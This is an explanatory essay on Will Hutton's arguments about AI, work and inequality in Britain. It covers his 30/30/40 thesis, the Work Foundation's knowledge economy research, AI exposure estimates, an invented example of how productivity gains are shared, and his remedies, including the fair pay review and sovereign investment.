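# Will Hutton on AI, jobs, work and inequality in Britain

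## Hutton, the Work Foundation and the knowledge economy

Will Hutton (born 1950) is a British political economist and journalist who has written for four decades about how British capitalism shares out work, pay and security. He began as a stockbroker, spent ten years at the BBC, where he was economics correspondent of *Newsnight* from 1983 to 1988, and became economics editor of the *Guardian* in 1990. From 1996 to 1998 he edited the *Observer*, the Sunday paper for which he later wrote a regular column. In 2000 he became chief executive of the Industrial Society, a body concerned with working life that took the name Work Foundation, and he ran it until 2008. He also co-founded the Big Innovation Centre, which grew out of the Foundation. He wrote columns on AI both before and after ChatGPT introduced the wider public to generative AI, software that produces text, images or code, in November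 2022. Many of the ideas in these columns go back to a book he published in 1995 and to research his staff did in the 2000s.

### The 30/30/40 society

Hutton's book *The State We're In* sold close to 150,000 copies in just over a year, by his own count in Labour Affairs' *Interview with Will Hutton*. In a passage quoted in *Feel-bad folly* (Hodges, 1996), it divides the British workforce into three groups, which Hutton called the 30/30/40 society. About 40 per cent of the workforce had tenured full-time jobs or secure self-employment. Another 30 per cent were casual workers, self-employed people without security, or part-timers who wanted full-time work. The bottom 30 per cent, whom Hutton called the marginalised, had no work or worked for poverty wages.

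Hutton defines the middle group by contract and hours, but the bottom group by low pay or having no job. A full-time cleaner with a permanent contract and a very low wage therefore belongs at the bottom, even if the job is secure. But most of the dispute that followed was about contracts alone.

In June 1996 William Waldegrave, a Treasury minister in the Conservative government, replied that most people's jobs were getting better. Of the jobs created since 1993, 45 per cent were professional, managerial or administrative, and 60 per cent were permanent. One of his sources was Peter Robinson of the London School of Economics, who placed himself on the centre-left and was surprised to hear a Conservative quote him. Robinson had gone through Hutton's book to see where the three groups came from. Hodges reports that he confirmed the split, then worked out the same shares for 1984 and found that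 very little had changed. Unemployment was worse and wages were much more unequal, but insecure work had not spread. On this evidence, Hutton was right about how many people lacked security but wrong to present it as new.

Later figures support the same conclusion. *Flexible employment and households in the UK*, by Cousins, cites TUC figures showing that permanent employees held 83 per cent of British jobs in 1984 and 82 per cent in 1999. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, had no obvious motive to play insecurity down.

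Both comparisons start in 1984, though, and Hutton's started in 1979. Robinson himself found one sharp break after 1979, in self-employment, which rose from about 7.5 per cent of workers to 13 per cent in 1990. The rise included barristers as well as cab drivers. A count of permanent contracts also doesn't show how long they last. An article in The Independent reported that jobs had become markedly shorter for men and for women without children. A man aged 16 to 19 would have held 1.38 jobs on average in 1975 and 3.07 in 1995. This didn't show in the overall average because the workforce was ageing and maternity rights let mothers keep their jobs for longer.

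People who lost a job after more than ten years at one firm were likely to take a 25 per cent pay cut in their next one, even if they found it within three months, according to *Yes, we do still feel insecure*, a leading article in The Independent written in answer to Waldegrave. This is probably the best defence of Hutton's middle group, because a job that is no more likely to end than before can still be less secure if losing it leads to a larger pay cut. However, a single figure does not establish that the cut had grown.

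### What the Work Foundation meant by the knowledge economy

Hutton was gloomier about institutions than about technology. He wrote *The State to Come*, a short sequel, in five weeks before the 1997 election. He begins it by praising British designers, pop musicians, accountants and makers of Formula One cars, and welcomes the choices that new technologies were opening up.

Tony Blair's government, which won that election, built much of its economic policy on the same hope. In a knowledge economy, most value comes from skills, research, design, software and brands, and less from physical plant. *From Knowledge Economy to Automation Anxiety* (O'Donovan, 2019), a history of the idea, traces the phrase to management theorists and sociologists of the 1960s and 1970s and says that no government used it as systematically as Blair's. Supporters held that well-paid, mentally demanding work could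 grow without any fixed limit and so make up for the skilled manual jobs that Britain had lost. They also expected workers to gain bargaining power, the ability to win a larger share of what a firm earns, because a company whose main asset is what its staff know has to pay to keep them. O'Donovan notes that the same change strengthens knowledge workers against other workers, so it can narrow the gap between labour and capital while widening the gap among workers.

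In May 2006 the Work Foundation started a three-year, £1.5 million research programme on the knowledge economy, backed by Gordon Brown, then chancellor. Paton (2006) reported the launch in *Shedding light on the knowledge economy*. Ian Brinkley, a former chief economist of the TUC, led the work, and the reports are credited to him and his colleagues. Hutton headed the Work Foundation for most of the programme, so he sponsored the research but did not produce its findings.

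Brinkley began by complaining that politicians used the term without knowing whom they meant. In his first paper, which the Foundation publicised in Onrec's *Knowledge economy debate needs to move beyond platitudes*, he tried two measures. The first was based on industries, and covered high- and medium-technology manufacturing, finance and business services, telecommunications, education and health. In 2002 these produced 41 per cent of the value added in the British economy, against 43 per cent in the United States and 35 per cent in Italy. The second was based on occupations. Managers, professionals and associate professionals (technicians and the like) rose from 31 per cent of British employment in 1984 to 41 per cent in 2006, and an official skills agency forecast 45 per cent by 2014. But that total includes people who run shops, garages and funeral parlours, so Brinkley removed almost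 a quarter of the managers and arrived at 38 per cent, or 11.1 million workers.

The Foundation expected most new jobs to come from this part of the economy, and by March 2008 it reported that most of those created in the past decade had. In its summary in Onrec's *Knowledge economy programme* (2008), the Foundation said that small and medium-sized firms had added 445,000 employees between 1995 and 2005 and had become much more concentrated in fields such as law, accountancy and engineering services. It also said that moving work abroad had not measurably reduced the number of knowledge jobs. Paton (2008), in *Knowledge economy managers ruling the world*, noted that most of the new posts in knowledge industries were at manager level, which is in some tension with Brinkley's own warning about counting managers.

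The vacuum cleaner maker Dyson became a common example of the hopeful case. When it moved production from Malmesbury to Malaysia, 550 production workers lost their jobs. The site later employed more people than ever, most of them scientists and engineers, according to the Institute for Employment Studies, a separate research body. But this compares only the number of jobs, and assembly workers would not automatically qualify for the new research and engineering posts.

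The forecast for routine work was bleaker. In *'Good work' in the knowledge economy*, Fauth, a researcher at the Foundation, sets out the reasoning that its researchers started from. Computers take over tasks that need precision and repetition, which are common in clerical and production jobs. They help highly skilled people develop products and tailor them to clients' needs. They do not take over work without a fixed routine, which includes much unskilled manual labour as well as analysis and design. If this is right, good and bad jobs both become more common, while those in between become scarcer. Fauth also gives a more optimistic reading, in which every occupation comes to need more skill.

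In later debates, a job's exposure to automation means the share of its tasks that a machine could do, which is not the same as the chance that the job disappears. Displacement means the loss of a job, or of its tasks, to a machine, whether or not other work replaces it. Under the theory that Fauth describes, exposure was high in the office pool and on the production line, and very low among analysts and creative staff.

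The Foundation ran its own survey to find out what people did at work. In *Knowledge workers and knowledge work*, Brinkley, Fauth and colleagues (2009) asked 2,011 workers how often they carried out each of 186 tasks. The researchers then graded the tasks by how much tacit knowledge they needed, meaning knowledge that people carry in their heads and that no manual contains. In a 2007 pilot with 194 people, Fauth had used statistical methods to find which tasks tend to go together and to group workers with a similar mix. The full survey also sorted workers by what they did rather than by job title or degree.

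The result was seven groups, whose sizes the Foundation gave in Onrec's *Employers squandering the talents of workers*. "Leaders and innovators" made up 11 per cent and "experts and analysts" 22 per cent, and the researchers treated these two as the core knowledge workers. The largest group was "assistants and clerks", at 28 per cent. That is striking after some thirty years in which computers were supposed to be replacing routine clerical work, though we cannot tell from one snapshot how much bigger the group used to be. The rest were information handlers (13 per cent), maintenance and logistics operators (11 per cent), care and welfare workers (7.5 per cent), and servers and sellers (7 per cent).

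By coincidence the report summed up the workforce as "30-30-40", but its groups were different from Hutton's. The survey's 40 per cent were the people whose jobs needed the least knowledge, while Hutton's were the secure people at the top.

### Good work

Hutton and his colleagues meant related but different things by good work. His own version starts with the company. An article in Times Higher Education quotes him describing the firm as the place where people "work and define their lives", and lists compulsory worker directors and comprehensive employment rights among his proposals. This is worker voice, meaning employees' formal say in decisions at work through unions, works councils or seats on company boards. It forms part of stakeholder capitalism, his long-held ideal of companies that answer to workers, customers and society as well as shareholders.

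He thought that such companies would be more efficient as well as kinder. In *The State to Come* he attacks the Conservative belief that efficiency comes from contracts that either side can always renegotiate. He argues that contracting becomes unstable and wasteful when one party has more power, money or knowledge than the other, so trust and fairness are central to an efficient economy. If this reasoning is applied to jobs, employees who expect the firm to drop them whenever it suits would have little reason to learn skills that only that firm can use, or to volunteer what they know. Hutton also doubted that goodwill would be enough, because a firm that cheats on such an arrangement profits at the expense of those that keep to it, so he wanted the arrangement written into law.

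The researchers looked at the job itself. Fauth lists pay, security and working time, along with control over one's work, interesting and varied tasks, chances to learn and progress, proper use of skills, social contact and the feeling of doing something useful. Her productivity argument is more modest than Hutton's. Employers in a knowledge economy depend on their workers' skills, so they lose money when they leave those skills unused. Autonomy here means control over how to do one's job, and a company can grant plenty of it without giving staff any say in whether to close the office.

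In the 2009 survey, 40 per cent of workers had more skills than their jobs required, and a fifth of graduates were in jobs with little knowledge content. Sixty-five per cent of workers described their organisation as bound by rules and policies, but only 5 per cent preferred it that way. In the middle of a recession, Brinkley advised employers to give people more autonomy and manage them less intensively. The survey figures indicate room for improvement, but they do not show that output rises when a firm follows this advice.

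Fauth also examined stress, using a 2005 European survey that covered 1,039 working adults in Britain. She had to use the crude occupational definition of a knowledge worker. Twenty per cent of these knowledge workers reported at least one stress symptom that they blamed on their work, against 9 per cent of other workers. Good prospects of keeping the job and progressing were associated with less stress, while challenging work, supposedly one of the attractions, was associated with more. Autonomy made no significant difference once she had allowed for the other features of the job. These findings are about stress rather than productivity, but they challenge the view that autonomy matters most and give some support to Hutton's older preoccupation with security.

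### Whether the promise held

Knowledge jobs did spread, but they had been spreading for a long time. According to Robinson's figures in Hodges, about 15 per cent of British jobs were professional, managerial or technical in 1951 and a third were by 1991, a rise of a little under half a percentage point a year. The pace in the Foundation's figures for 1984 to 2006 is almost exactly the same. The definitions may not match perfectly, but there is no sign in these figures that a computer revolution sped up the growth.

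For those inside the core, the new jobs were decent and fairly conventional. Knowledge workers in the 2009 survey were no more likely than others to be self-employed, work part-time or hold several jobs, and they stayed with their employers for about as long. They were more likely to work nine to five. Up to 60 per cent had some choice over their hours, compared with fewer than 40 per cent in the least knowledge-intensive jobs, but only one in ten could set their schedules freely. However, Fauth cites evidence that, across the economy as a whole, the share of workers with discretion over their tasks had fallen since the 1990s while work had become more intense.

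Pay did not rise as the optimists had hoped. According to a TUC pamphlet, the share of national income that went to wages fell from the mid-1970s to as little as 53 per cent by 2008, and middle and lower earners bore most of the loss. Some unskilled and semi-skilled jobs paid little more in real terms than in the late 1970s. The TUC, which has a stake in this argument, chiefly blames the political turn of the 1980s and says technology and global competition sped up the decline. Hutton argues much the same in his books. O'Donovan dates the gap between economic growth and average living standards to before the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis cannot explain how it began. In 2011, after Hutton had stepped down as chief executive, the Foundation still maintained that only the knowledge economy could supply the jobs Britain needed, according to HR Magazine's *Work Foundation report says 'knowledge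 economy' is the UK's only hope*.

Later evidence on job security supports Hutton's 1995 argument more than it supports the research programme he sponsored. *The Insecure Economy* (2022), by the think tank Autonomy, scored insecurity across the labour market and found that all nine major occupational groups, including managers, were less secure than in 2005. Health and education count as knowledge industries on the definition Brinkley used, yet insecurity in health and social care had risen by 51 per cent since 2005, and education scored 40 per cent worse than finance and insurance. The average 20-year-old was 4.6 times as insecure as the average 60-year-old. Such scores depend heavily on what goes into them. Using a different approach, Kirsten Sehnbruch of the London School of Economics classed up to a quarter of British jobs as bad or poor quality, according to LSE's *One in four UK jobs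 are "bad jobs" or "poor quality employment"* (2023). That is close to Hutton's bottom 30 per cent, but her figure covers only people in work, while his included people without jobs.

O'Donovan thinks the programme was bound to disappoint because it rested on a mistaken picture of the economy. Its egalitarian promise was that anyone with an education could join the knowledge economy. Once machines can do part of an educated person's work, it matters a great deal who owns the machines and the data behind them. A degree also no longer protects graduates as the theory of routine tasks had led them to expect. His article appeared in March 2019, a month after Hutton took up AI in his column.

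## What Hutton says AI does to jobs and who gains

Hutton's main worry about AI is who will get the money it makes. He sets this out in *This Time No Mistakes*, his 2024 book on how to repair Britain. According to Stephens (2024), in a review of the same title, Hutton thinks an AI-driven age makes a new public philosophy urgent. It would combine social democracy with progressive liberalism to make capitalism benefit everyone instead of piling up wealth for a few.

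In Hutton's account, the danger comes at least as much from British companies as from the software. He describes British capitalism as too dependent on banking, short-termist in its investment and uninterested in its workforce. If he is right, we should expect many firms to use AI to cut this year's wage bill and few to train their staff to do something new with it.

Hutton still supports growth, and Stephens, who researches job quality, notes that he ends up making productivity (output per hour of work) central to his plan. That gives him a reason to want AI, which governments and companies now present as the solution to stagnant productivity. Tholen and Westwood (2026), in *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem*, object that talk of productivity hides the prior question of who captures the gains. Hutton does ask that question, but a government that followed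 his plan could still call rising output a success while pay stood still. Stephens also finds no full theory of wellbeing in the book, and without one it is hard to say whether a worker who gets a pay rise but loses control over the job is better off.

### What changed after ChatGPT

Hutton is president of the Academy of Social Sciences and hosts its podcast. The episode list in the Academy's *The We Society Podcast* shows no titles about AI in the first two seasons. In the third, Hutton talked to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts about AI and the next industrial revolution. In October 2023 he asked the economist Daniel Susskind how livelihoods would change over the next decade and how governments should prepare, according to the Academy's *Will Artificial Intelligence see us lose our jobs?* (2023). By 2026 he was also discussing AI in public services and the power of those who hold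 people's data.

The list of guests shows what Hutton thought worth asking about, but their opinions are not his, so it is not evidence that he changed his mind. In January 2025 he still spoke of how to "harness" AI, in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Season 7 of the We Society podcast out now*. That month he interviewed the sociologist Anthony Elliott about AI and anxiety at work. According to the programme notes, the Academy of Social Sciences' *Anxiety, Artificial Intelligence and work with Anthony Elliott*, Silicon Valley holds the power while governments and the public are on the sidelines. The notes are unsigned, but they fit what Hutton had written in his book the year before.

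His last guest of the spring 2026 season was Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate who believes that economies thrive on creative destruction, in which new methods drive growth and make older industries and jobs obsolete. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Harnessing Creative Destruction with Philippe Aghion* mentions Finland as a country where the government supports this process. If Aghion is right that growth depends on some jobs disappearing, a policy that protects every job would also hold back the productivity that Hutton wants.

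Hutton began to discuss AI regularly only after 2022, but he approached it with a question he had asked in the 1990s about who prospers and why. He argued then that the rules of British companies mattered more than their technology.

### Exposed tasks and lost jobs

The best-known British estimates of AI's effect on work are estimates of exposure. In March 2024 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, found that existing generative AI could affect 11 per cent of the tasks British workers do, and 59 per cent if companies built it more deeply into their operations. The headline of its press release, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*, gave a number of jobs rather than a share of tasks. But 8 million is the top of a range, and other scenarios in the same analysis had large gains in wages and national income.

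If the 11 per cent were spread evenly, each worker would have about half a day a week freed, and no one would need to lose their job. If it were concentrated in a few occupations, whole jobs could disappear. At 59 per cent, an even spread would free almost three days a week per worker, and employers would be unlikely to leave staffing unchanged. The number of jobs lost at a given level of exposure therefore depends heavily on how firms reorganise the work.

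IPPR found that back-office, entry-level and part-time jobs were the most exposed to AI, and that women were considerably more affected than men. The Work Foundation's researchers had expected computers to take over back-office work, but they had also expected analysis and design to be safe. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* points out that AI can now do complex cognitive work that people once considered exclusively human, so the "experts and analysts" of the 2009 survey can no longer count on being hard to replace.

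Sceptics are right to question the record of such forecasts. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank on living standards, recalls a widely publicised claim from a decade ago that computers put 35 per cent of British jobs at risk. A headline at the time said robots would take 15 million more. Nothing on that scale happened. An opinion piece in The Spectator, *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (2026), blames the forecasters' method of breaking a job into tasks, scoring the ones a machine could do and predicting a crisis from the result. This is a good reason to doubt that people will lose their jobs just because a machine could do many of their tasks, but a weaker reason to expect little change now, since the old forecasts predate systems that can write, analyse and program.

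### How an elite could capture the gains

Hutton found a longer history for his argument in *Power and Progress* (2023), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In his summary of the book's case, quoted by MIT News, waves of new technology make an economy more productive and much richer, but the "incumbent elite" takes the new wealth. A political struggle then follows to contain the inequality and share out the prosperity.

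A new technology lets a firm produce more with the same labour, which lowers the cost of producing a given amount. Owners, workers and customers then compete for the saving, and the side with more bargaining power gets more of it, so higher productivity does not guarantee higher wages.

Acemoglu and Johnson also think the technology itself can be better or worse for workers. On the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW)'s blog, one of them describes "so-so" automation, which takes over simple clerical tasks and disrupts wages for only a small gain in productivity. The alternative is a machine that is useful to people, such as a calculator, which has no intelligence but helps its user do more sophisticated work. In a later paper with David Autor, discussed in Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro worker* (2026), they define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and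 expertise more valuable. The Conversable Economist blogger contrasts telephone switchboard operators, whom machines replaced outright, with his own job, in which the internet lets him check many more of the articles that writers cite.

The economist Paul Seabright reviewed *Power and Progress* harshly in the TLS (2023). He thought it unclear whom the book was arguing against, since hardly any serious person believes that technology leads relentlessly to a better world. He also pointed out what look like contradictions. The book says that technological change is never enough by itself to raise wages, then attributes the good wages of the 1950s and 1960s to technologies that created as many opportunities as they displaced. It describes the promise of AI as overblown and its effect on employment as limited, but a few pages later calls AI "the mother of all inappropriate technologies".

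Most of these apparent contradictions can be resolved. New opportunities for workers may be necessary for higher wages but not sufficient, because workers may also need the power to claim a share. The idea of so-so automation explains how a technology can both disappoint and do harm. When software replaces a clerk but saves the firm very little, the clerk loses a job and there is hardly any new wealth to pay for another. But the claim that AI's effect on employment is limited is hard to reconcile with calling AI the worst case of all.

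Seabright's historical objection is more damaging. The book says that medieval peasants gained little because a small elite took most of the extra output. Seabright replies that real wages in western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death, and that when they fell again more than a century later, the cause was population growth, not a return of feudalism. Plague, not invention, raised those wages, so the episode doesn't show that peasants shared in the gains from windmills. But it does show that elites could not simply hold wages down, and that a shortage of workers can give them bargaining power without new laws or institutions.

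Labour scarcity gives Hutton's worry about AI a firmer basis than talk of elites does. Software that can do a clerk's work makes clerks less scarce, the opposite of a plague's effect, so their bargaining power would fall even if every employer were well-meaning. It also reverses what Blair-era optimists expected, which was that firms would pay more because they depended on what their staff knew.

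Seabright's other main objection is that almost every technology helps some groups and replaces others, in proportions that are hard to predict. For example, search tools that help an editor check sources may leave library staff with less work. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to steer inventors towards pro-worker AI, but less so for Hutton's argument about sharing, because a society can decide how to divide the gains after it has seen who receives them.

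### An illustration: 80 people do the work of 100

The figures in this example are invented. A firm employs 100 people at £35,000 each, a wage bill of £3.5 million a year. It introduces AI, and 80 people can now do the same work for £2.8 million. The firm saves £700,000 a year, before redundancy payments and software costs.

Suppose competition forces the firm to pass £200,000 on to its customers in lower prices, however much bargaining power its workers have. The firm and its workers can bargain over the other £500,000.

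| Where the £700,000 goes | Strong workers | Weak workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rises for the 80 who stay | £350,000 (£4,375 each) | £40,000 (£500 each) |
| Lower prices | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Extra profit | £150,000 | £460,000 |

The technology, the output and the number of jobs are the same in both columns. Strong workers get a rise of 12.5 per cent, weak ones get 1.4 per cent, and the owners keep the difference. This part of Hutton's case holds up best, and it does not depend on any forecast about AI.

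But the £700,000 was the wages of the 20 people who left. Suppose they all find new jobs at 25 per cent less pay, the cut that long-serving workers typically took in the 1990s. They lose £8,750 each, or £175,000 together. Where workers have strong bargaining power, the 100 original employees are still £175,000 better off as a group, though 20 of them are worse off. Where it is weak, the group is £135,000 worse off. Bargaining power inside the firm doesn't help the people who have left, but it determines whether the original workforce gains or loses overall.

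Workers in a strong bargaining position might also ask for shorter hours instead of more pay. If the work can be divided that way, all 100 could keep their jobs and work a four-day week for the same £35,000. The whole gain would then go to the staff, leaving nothing for lower prices or higher profit.

If lower prices brought in a quarter more orders, the firm would need all 100 people again, which is how a company can adopt AI and keep hiring. But on sales of £5 million, £200,000 pays for a price cut of only 4 per cent, and in few markets would that raise orders by a quarter. If the AI itself costs £200,000 a year, that money goes to the supplier before the firm's workers and owners start bargaining, and even a strong union in the office has no influence over it.

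### Hiring and pay in Britain

A firm can go from 100 people to 80 without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace those who leave. The people who lose out are then those it would have hired, many of them young. Hiring is therefore a sensible place to look for early effects, especially as IPPR counted entry-level work among the most exposed to AI.

In June 2026 hiring was falling faster in London than in any other major British city. Koopman (2026), in *'AI is not killing all these jobs'*, reported the view of LinkedIn's UK head that AI was not the main cause, which leaves open that it was a smaller one. LinkedIn has data on a great deal of hiring, but its owner, Microsoft, sells AI and so has an interest in the question. London has many of the office jobs that AI can affect, which is a reason to suspect AI. But a downturn in finance or professional services would also hit London first, and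 a citywide fall in hiring doesn't show which is the cause.

The Spectator piece cites more encouraging evidence from the eurozone, a European Central Bank study of 5,000 firms in which those that adopted AI were 4 per cent more likely to hire. This counts against the idea that adoption leads directly to job cuts. But firms that were already growing may be more likely to adopt AI, and those that expand with its help may take business from rivals that then cut staff. The figure also doesn't distinguish junior posts from senior ones.

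Neither piece of evidence tests Hutton's central claim, which is about how the gains are shared. The firm in the example has 80 jobs whether its workers are strong or weak, so counting jobs can't show how strong they are. The test would be whether pay keeps up with output per worker in firms that adopt AI.

The closest British evidence on worker power concerns the quality of jobs. Warwick Business School describes a survey of 1,000 UK firms for the Pissarides Review, a study of the future of work. It found that new technology led to better jobs more often where firms gave employees a large part in decisions and developed their skills. James Hayton, who co-wrote the review, says such firms tend to use technology to support people's work and not just to drive efficiency. This is what Hutton would predict. But firms that consult their staff may also be better run in other ways, and the better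 jobs may not be better paid.

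## Hutton's remedies and the objections to them

Most of Hutton's remedies are older than his interest in AI. In *Labour's chance* (2024), an essay for Prospect magazine, he calls for company reform, new employment rights, a sovereign wealth fund and higher taxes on wealth, without mentioning AI. *How to fix Britain. This time, no mistakes*, an extract from his 2024 book, mentions AI once, in a list of problems that countries can only solve together. The book presents its philosophy as an answer to the AI age, but the measures belong to a general programme for Britain. We therefore have to work out how they would change a firm's use of AI.

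### Companies with a purpose

Hutton wants to reform companies rather than rely on taxing them afterwards. Stephens contrasts this with Anthony Crosland, a Labour thinker of the 1950s, who favoured leaving private firms much as they were and redistributing the proceeds. Hutton would make his stakeholder ideal compulsory. Eagleton writes in *Stakeholder capitalism again* that Hutton starts from the premise that a business exists to serve a social purpose and that profit is a by-product. Hutton finds a precedent in early British companies, which had to declare a purpose when they incorporated.

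British law already requires directors to consider their employees, but only as part of making the company succeed for its shareholders. The firm in the earlier example could do the work of 100 people with 80. If its board kept all 100 on a four-day week, shareholders could fairly ask why it had given up £700,000 a year. If the company's stated purpose included decent work, the board would have an answer, though nothing would oblige it to keep all 100. A purpose broad enough for every company to adopt can also justify almost any decision. The same board could defend cutting 20 jobs by pointing to customers who want lower prices.

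Hutton points out that most companies of any size depend on the state for research money, a licence, a subsidy or a contract. He proposes a "grand bargain" in which they accept fair workplaces and, especially in the regulated utilities, put public benefit before profit. In return they would get stable taxes and regulation, and finance from a much larger British Business Bank, the state's development bank. A public contract can be more specific than a statement of purpose, and could, for instance, require a supplier to offer retraining before it replaces anyone with software. But this gives the government little hold over an advertising agency or a law firm with only private clients, the sort of office where AI can do a lot of the work.

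Hutton has been asking for such reforms since 1995, and Eagleton recalls that Blair ignored him after taking office. In *Things Can Only Get Better, the Remix*, a review of the 2024 book, Cairncross doubts that many of his financial, corporate and social proposals will ever happen. That judgement is about politics and doesn't show that the proposals would fail if adopted. The political obstacles still matter for AI, because firms are deciding now how to use it.

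### A say in how firms use AI

Hutton has had more success on employment rights. In 2024 he urged Labour not to retreat from its promise of much better rights from the first day in a job. The Employment Rights Act followed in 2025, and Midgley, Sharp and colleagues welcome the new rights it gives workers to reach a union at their workplace. But ministers did retreat on unfair dismissal, settling for protection after six months. Burke, Ewing and Hendy, who campaign for trade union rights, say the Act falls short of what Labour promised. They want Andy Burnham, who has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, to pass a second Act.

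These are general workplace rights. IPPR has proposed others that deal specifically with AI. Employers would have to tell staff what AI they use, and consult or even negotiate with them before introducing more. Unions would gain new bargaining rights, and workers would sit on company boards.

Hutton agrees about the board seats, which he has wanted since the 1990s. But a worker director may see AI only as a line in the annual budget. Managers well below the board make many of the decisions about who checks an AI system's output and which tasks stay with people. A duty to consult applies to a particular system in a particular office, while staff can still influence those decisions, so IPPR's proposal suits AI better than Hutton's does.

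Employers might object that consultation slows them down while a rival goes ahead. The TUC (2026) replies that workers understand the tasks and risks of their jobs in a way that boards and outside technology companies do not. They can tell an employer where a tool would be useful, and they notice when it makes mistakes. This is convincing for software that helps people, such as a program that drafts letters for a clerk to correct, but less so for software that could replace the clerk, who then has a good reason to keep quiet about how well it works. To get honest advice, the firm would probably have to offer something in return, such as a job guarantee or a share of the savings.

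Stronger rights can also make people more expensive to employ, which makes software more attractive when a post falls vacant. But a firm that pays more for its staff also has more reason to equip them to produce more.

Hutton says less about training. He wants a society with a "floor" of support for everyone and a "ladder" of opportunity. He welcomes Labour's aim of improving further education and lifelong learning, but his essay proposes no scheme for people whose occupation is shrinking. IPPR suggests a levy, with automatic enrolment, that would pay into a shared fund. Each worker would have a digital wallet to spend on training, legal help or membership of a union or similar body. Workers would keep the money when they changed jobs, so the scheme could reach those with no union and no settled employer.

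A shared fund also gets round the old problem that a firm that trains its staff may lose them to one that doesn't. But training does not create vacancies. If companies stop replacing junior staff who leave, a training credit may only help one applicant get ahead of another.

### The fair pay review

In 2010 the coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats asked Hutton to review pay in the public sector. According to the UK government's *Government launches review of fair pay in the public sector*, he was to recommend how to ensure that no manager earned more than twenty times as much as the lowest-paid person in the same organisation. A later government announcement said that at the interim stage he favoured a limit that organisations could exceed in exceptional cases if they explained why.

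He rejected a fixed cap in his final report, the *Hutton Review of Fair Pay in the public sector* (2011). He objected that the limit on top pay would depend on who an organisation's lowest-paid staff happened to be. Under such a cap, a hospital with cleaners on the minimum wage at the time could have paid its chief executive up to £246,000, while a small regulator whose lowest salary was £20,000 could have paid £400,000 for a much easier job. The hospital could also have raised its limit by outsourcing its cleaning.

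The cap also conflicted with his idea of fairness, which he calls "due desert" and had argued for in *Them and Us* (2010). He thinks an organisation should reward people at every level in proportion to what they contribute, and not for luck or other people's efforts. So he recommended that every public body publish the ratio of its top pay to its median pay, and that listed companies do the same from January 2012. Senior managers in public bodies would have to earn back part of their basic pay each year by meeting agreed objectives. Employees would help judge them by sitting on the committees that set managers' pay.

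The public wanted a tougher remedy than Hutton's. IPPR's *Public think Hutton Review should go further on public sector pay ratio* (2011) reported a poll in which 61 per cent of people favoured limiting top pay to ten times the lowest pay or less, and only 9 per cent wanted no limit. Lanning (2011), in *Hutton report does not explain how to make pay fair*, criticised Hutton for dropping a popular idea. Pepper (2011), in *The Hutton review is unlikely to solve the "wicked" problem*, warned that some of the recommendations might have the opposite of their intended effect. Publishing pay figures could raise pay if boards used them to see what others were paying and none wanted to pay its own chief executive less than the average. Hutton expected boards to be more afraid of the public, and proposed that the government step in where they were not.

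Osborne (2011), then chancellor, welcomed the report on the day it came out. Of its proposals, pay disclosure is the one that became routine. Public bodies now give the ratio of top to median pay in their annual accounts, and large listed companies have had to publish one for their chief executives since 2019, seven years later than Hutton had asked.

However, the ratio is a poor guide to how AI affects pay. Suppose a company has 60 clerks on £25,000, 40 specialists on £50,000 and a chief executive on £500,000. The median is £25,000, so the ratio is 20. If software replaces 30 of the clerks, the median employee becomes a specialist and the ratio falls to 10. By this measure pay has become more equal, although 30 people have lost their jobs and nobody has had a pay rise.

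Another of Hutton's recommendations, which he called gainsharing, is more relevant to AI. He wanted government departments to share the rewards of greater efficiency with all the employees who had contributed, so that executives could not keep them. He proposed this more than ten years before ChatGPT, but the rule also applies to gains from new technology. In the firm that went from 100 people to 80, it would give the 80 a claim on the £700,000 even if they had little bargaining power.

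A share for those who stay would give nothing to the 20 who left. Hutton's principle of desert does little to help them, because they did not contribute to the new way of working. But his report also holds that nobody should suffer for brute bad luck, and losing a job to software seems a clear case of that. The share would therefore need to come with redundancy pay or retraining for those who leave.

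### Would British ownership help workers?

Hutton has long complained that Britain starts good companies and then sells them. In the Prospect essay he counts fifty firms sold abroad that would otherwise have been in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. He adds that Britain has produced more billion-dollar startups than any other European economy, but that many now have foreign owners. He blames a shortage of large investors at home. Companies listed in London are worth little more than half as much as comparable American ones, which makes them cheap to buy. He proposes merging small pension funds into a few very large ones and setting up a big sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

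Two of the best-known sales were in AI and computing. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, for £400 million according to one of the press accounts cited by the AI Now Institute, and SoftBank of Japan bought Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, in 2016. Yet the foreword to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published by the technology department, DSIT, lists both among the pioneering firms that Britain is home to. That is reasonable if the measure is where people work, but a foreign owner can keep the jobs in London or Cambridge while the profits and final control of the company go elsewhere.

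The government's answer is sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity owned or controlled within a country rather than rented from foreign firms. It set up a unit for this in 2025 as part of the plan, with the venture capitalist James Wise as chair, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). In April 2026 the unit launched a £500 million fund, which usually invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company. The unit also offers startups up to a million hours of computing on specialised chips. The fund focuses on a few fields in which it thinks British firms could lead, and in *From investment to sovereignty* it names medical research, efficient computing and AI safety among them.

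The fund's first investment was in Callosum, which builds computing infrastructure for AI. The UK government announced at the same time that six other startups would get time on public supercomputers, and that the fund would have first refusal on future investments in some of those startups. In August the fund backed a company redesigning AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026). In November it invested in the chip designer Fractile and the defence firm Agon. The Budget that autumn added £140 million (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*, 2026).

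Ministers promise that the returns will directly benefit British workers, according to the Cabinet Office's announcement of the Fractile deal, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The returns seem unlikely to benefit many of them, because Fractile will mostly need engineers, as Dyson did after its production moved abroad.

The public's share of the profit is also likely to be small. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* notes that the fund does not disclose how much it invests in each company. If it paid £10 million for its stake in Fractile, which is worth over £5 billion, it would own at most 0.2 per cent. If Fractile then became ten times as valuable, the fund would make about £90 million, less than £3 for each person in work in Britain. Part of the profit would go to Google's parent company, which already owns DeepMind, because it also owns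 CapitalG, another investor in Fractile.

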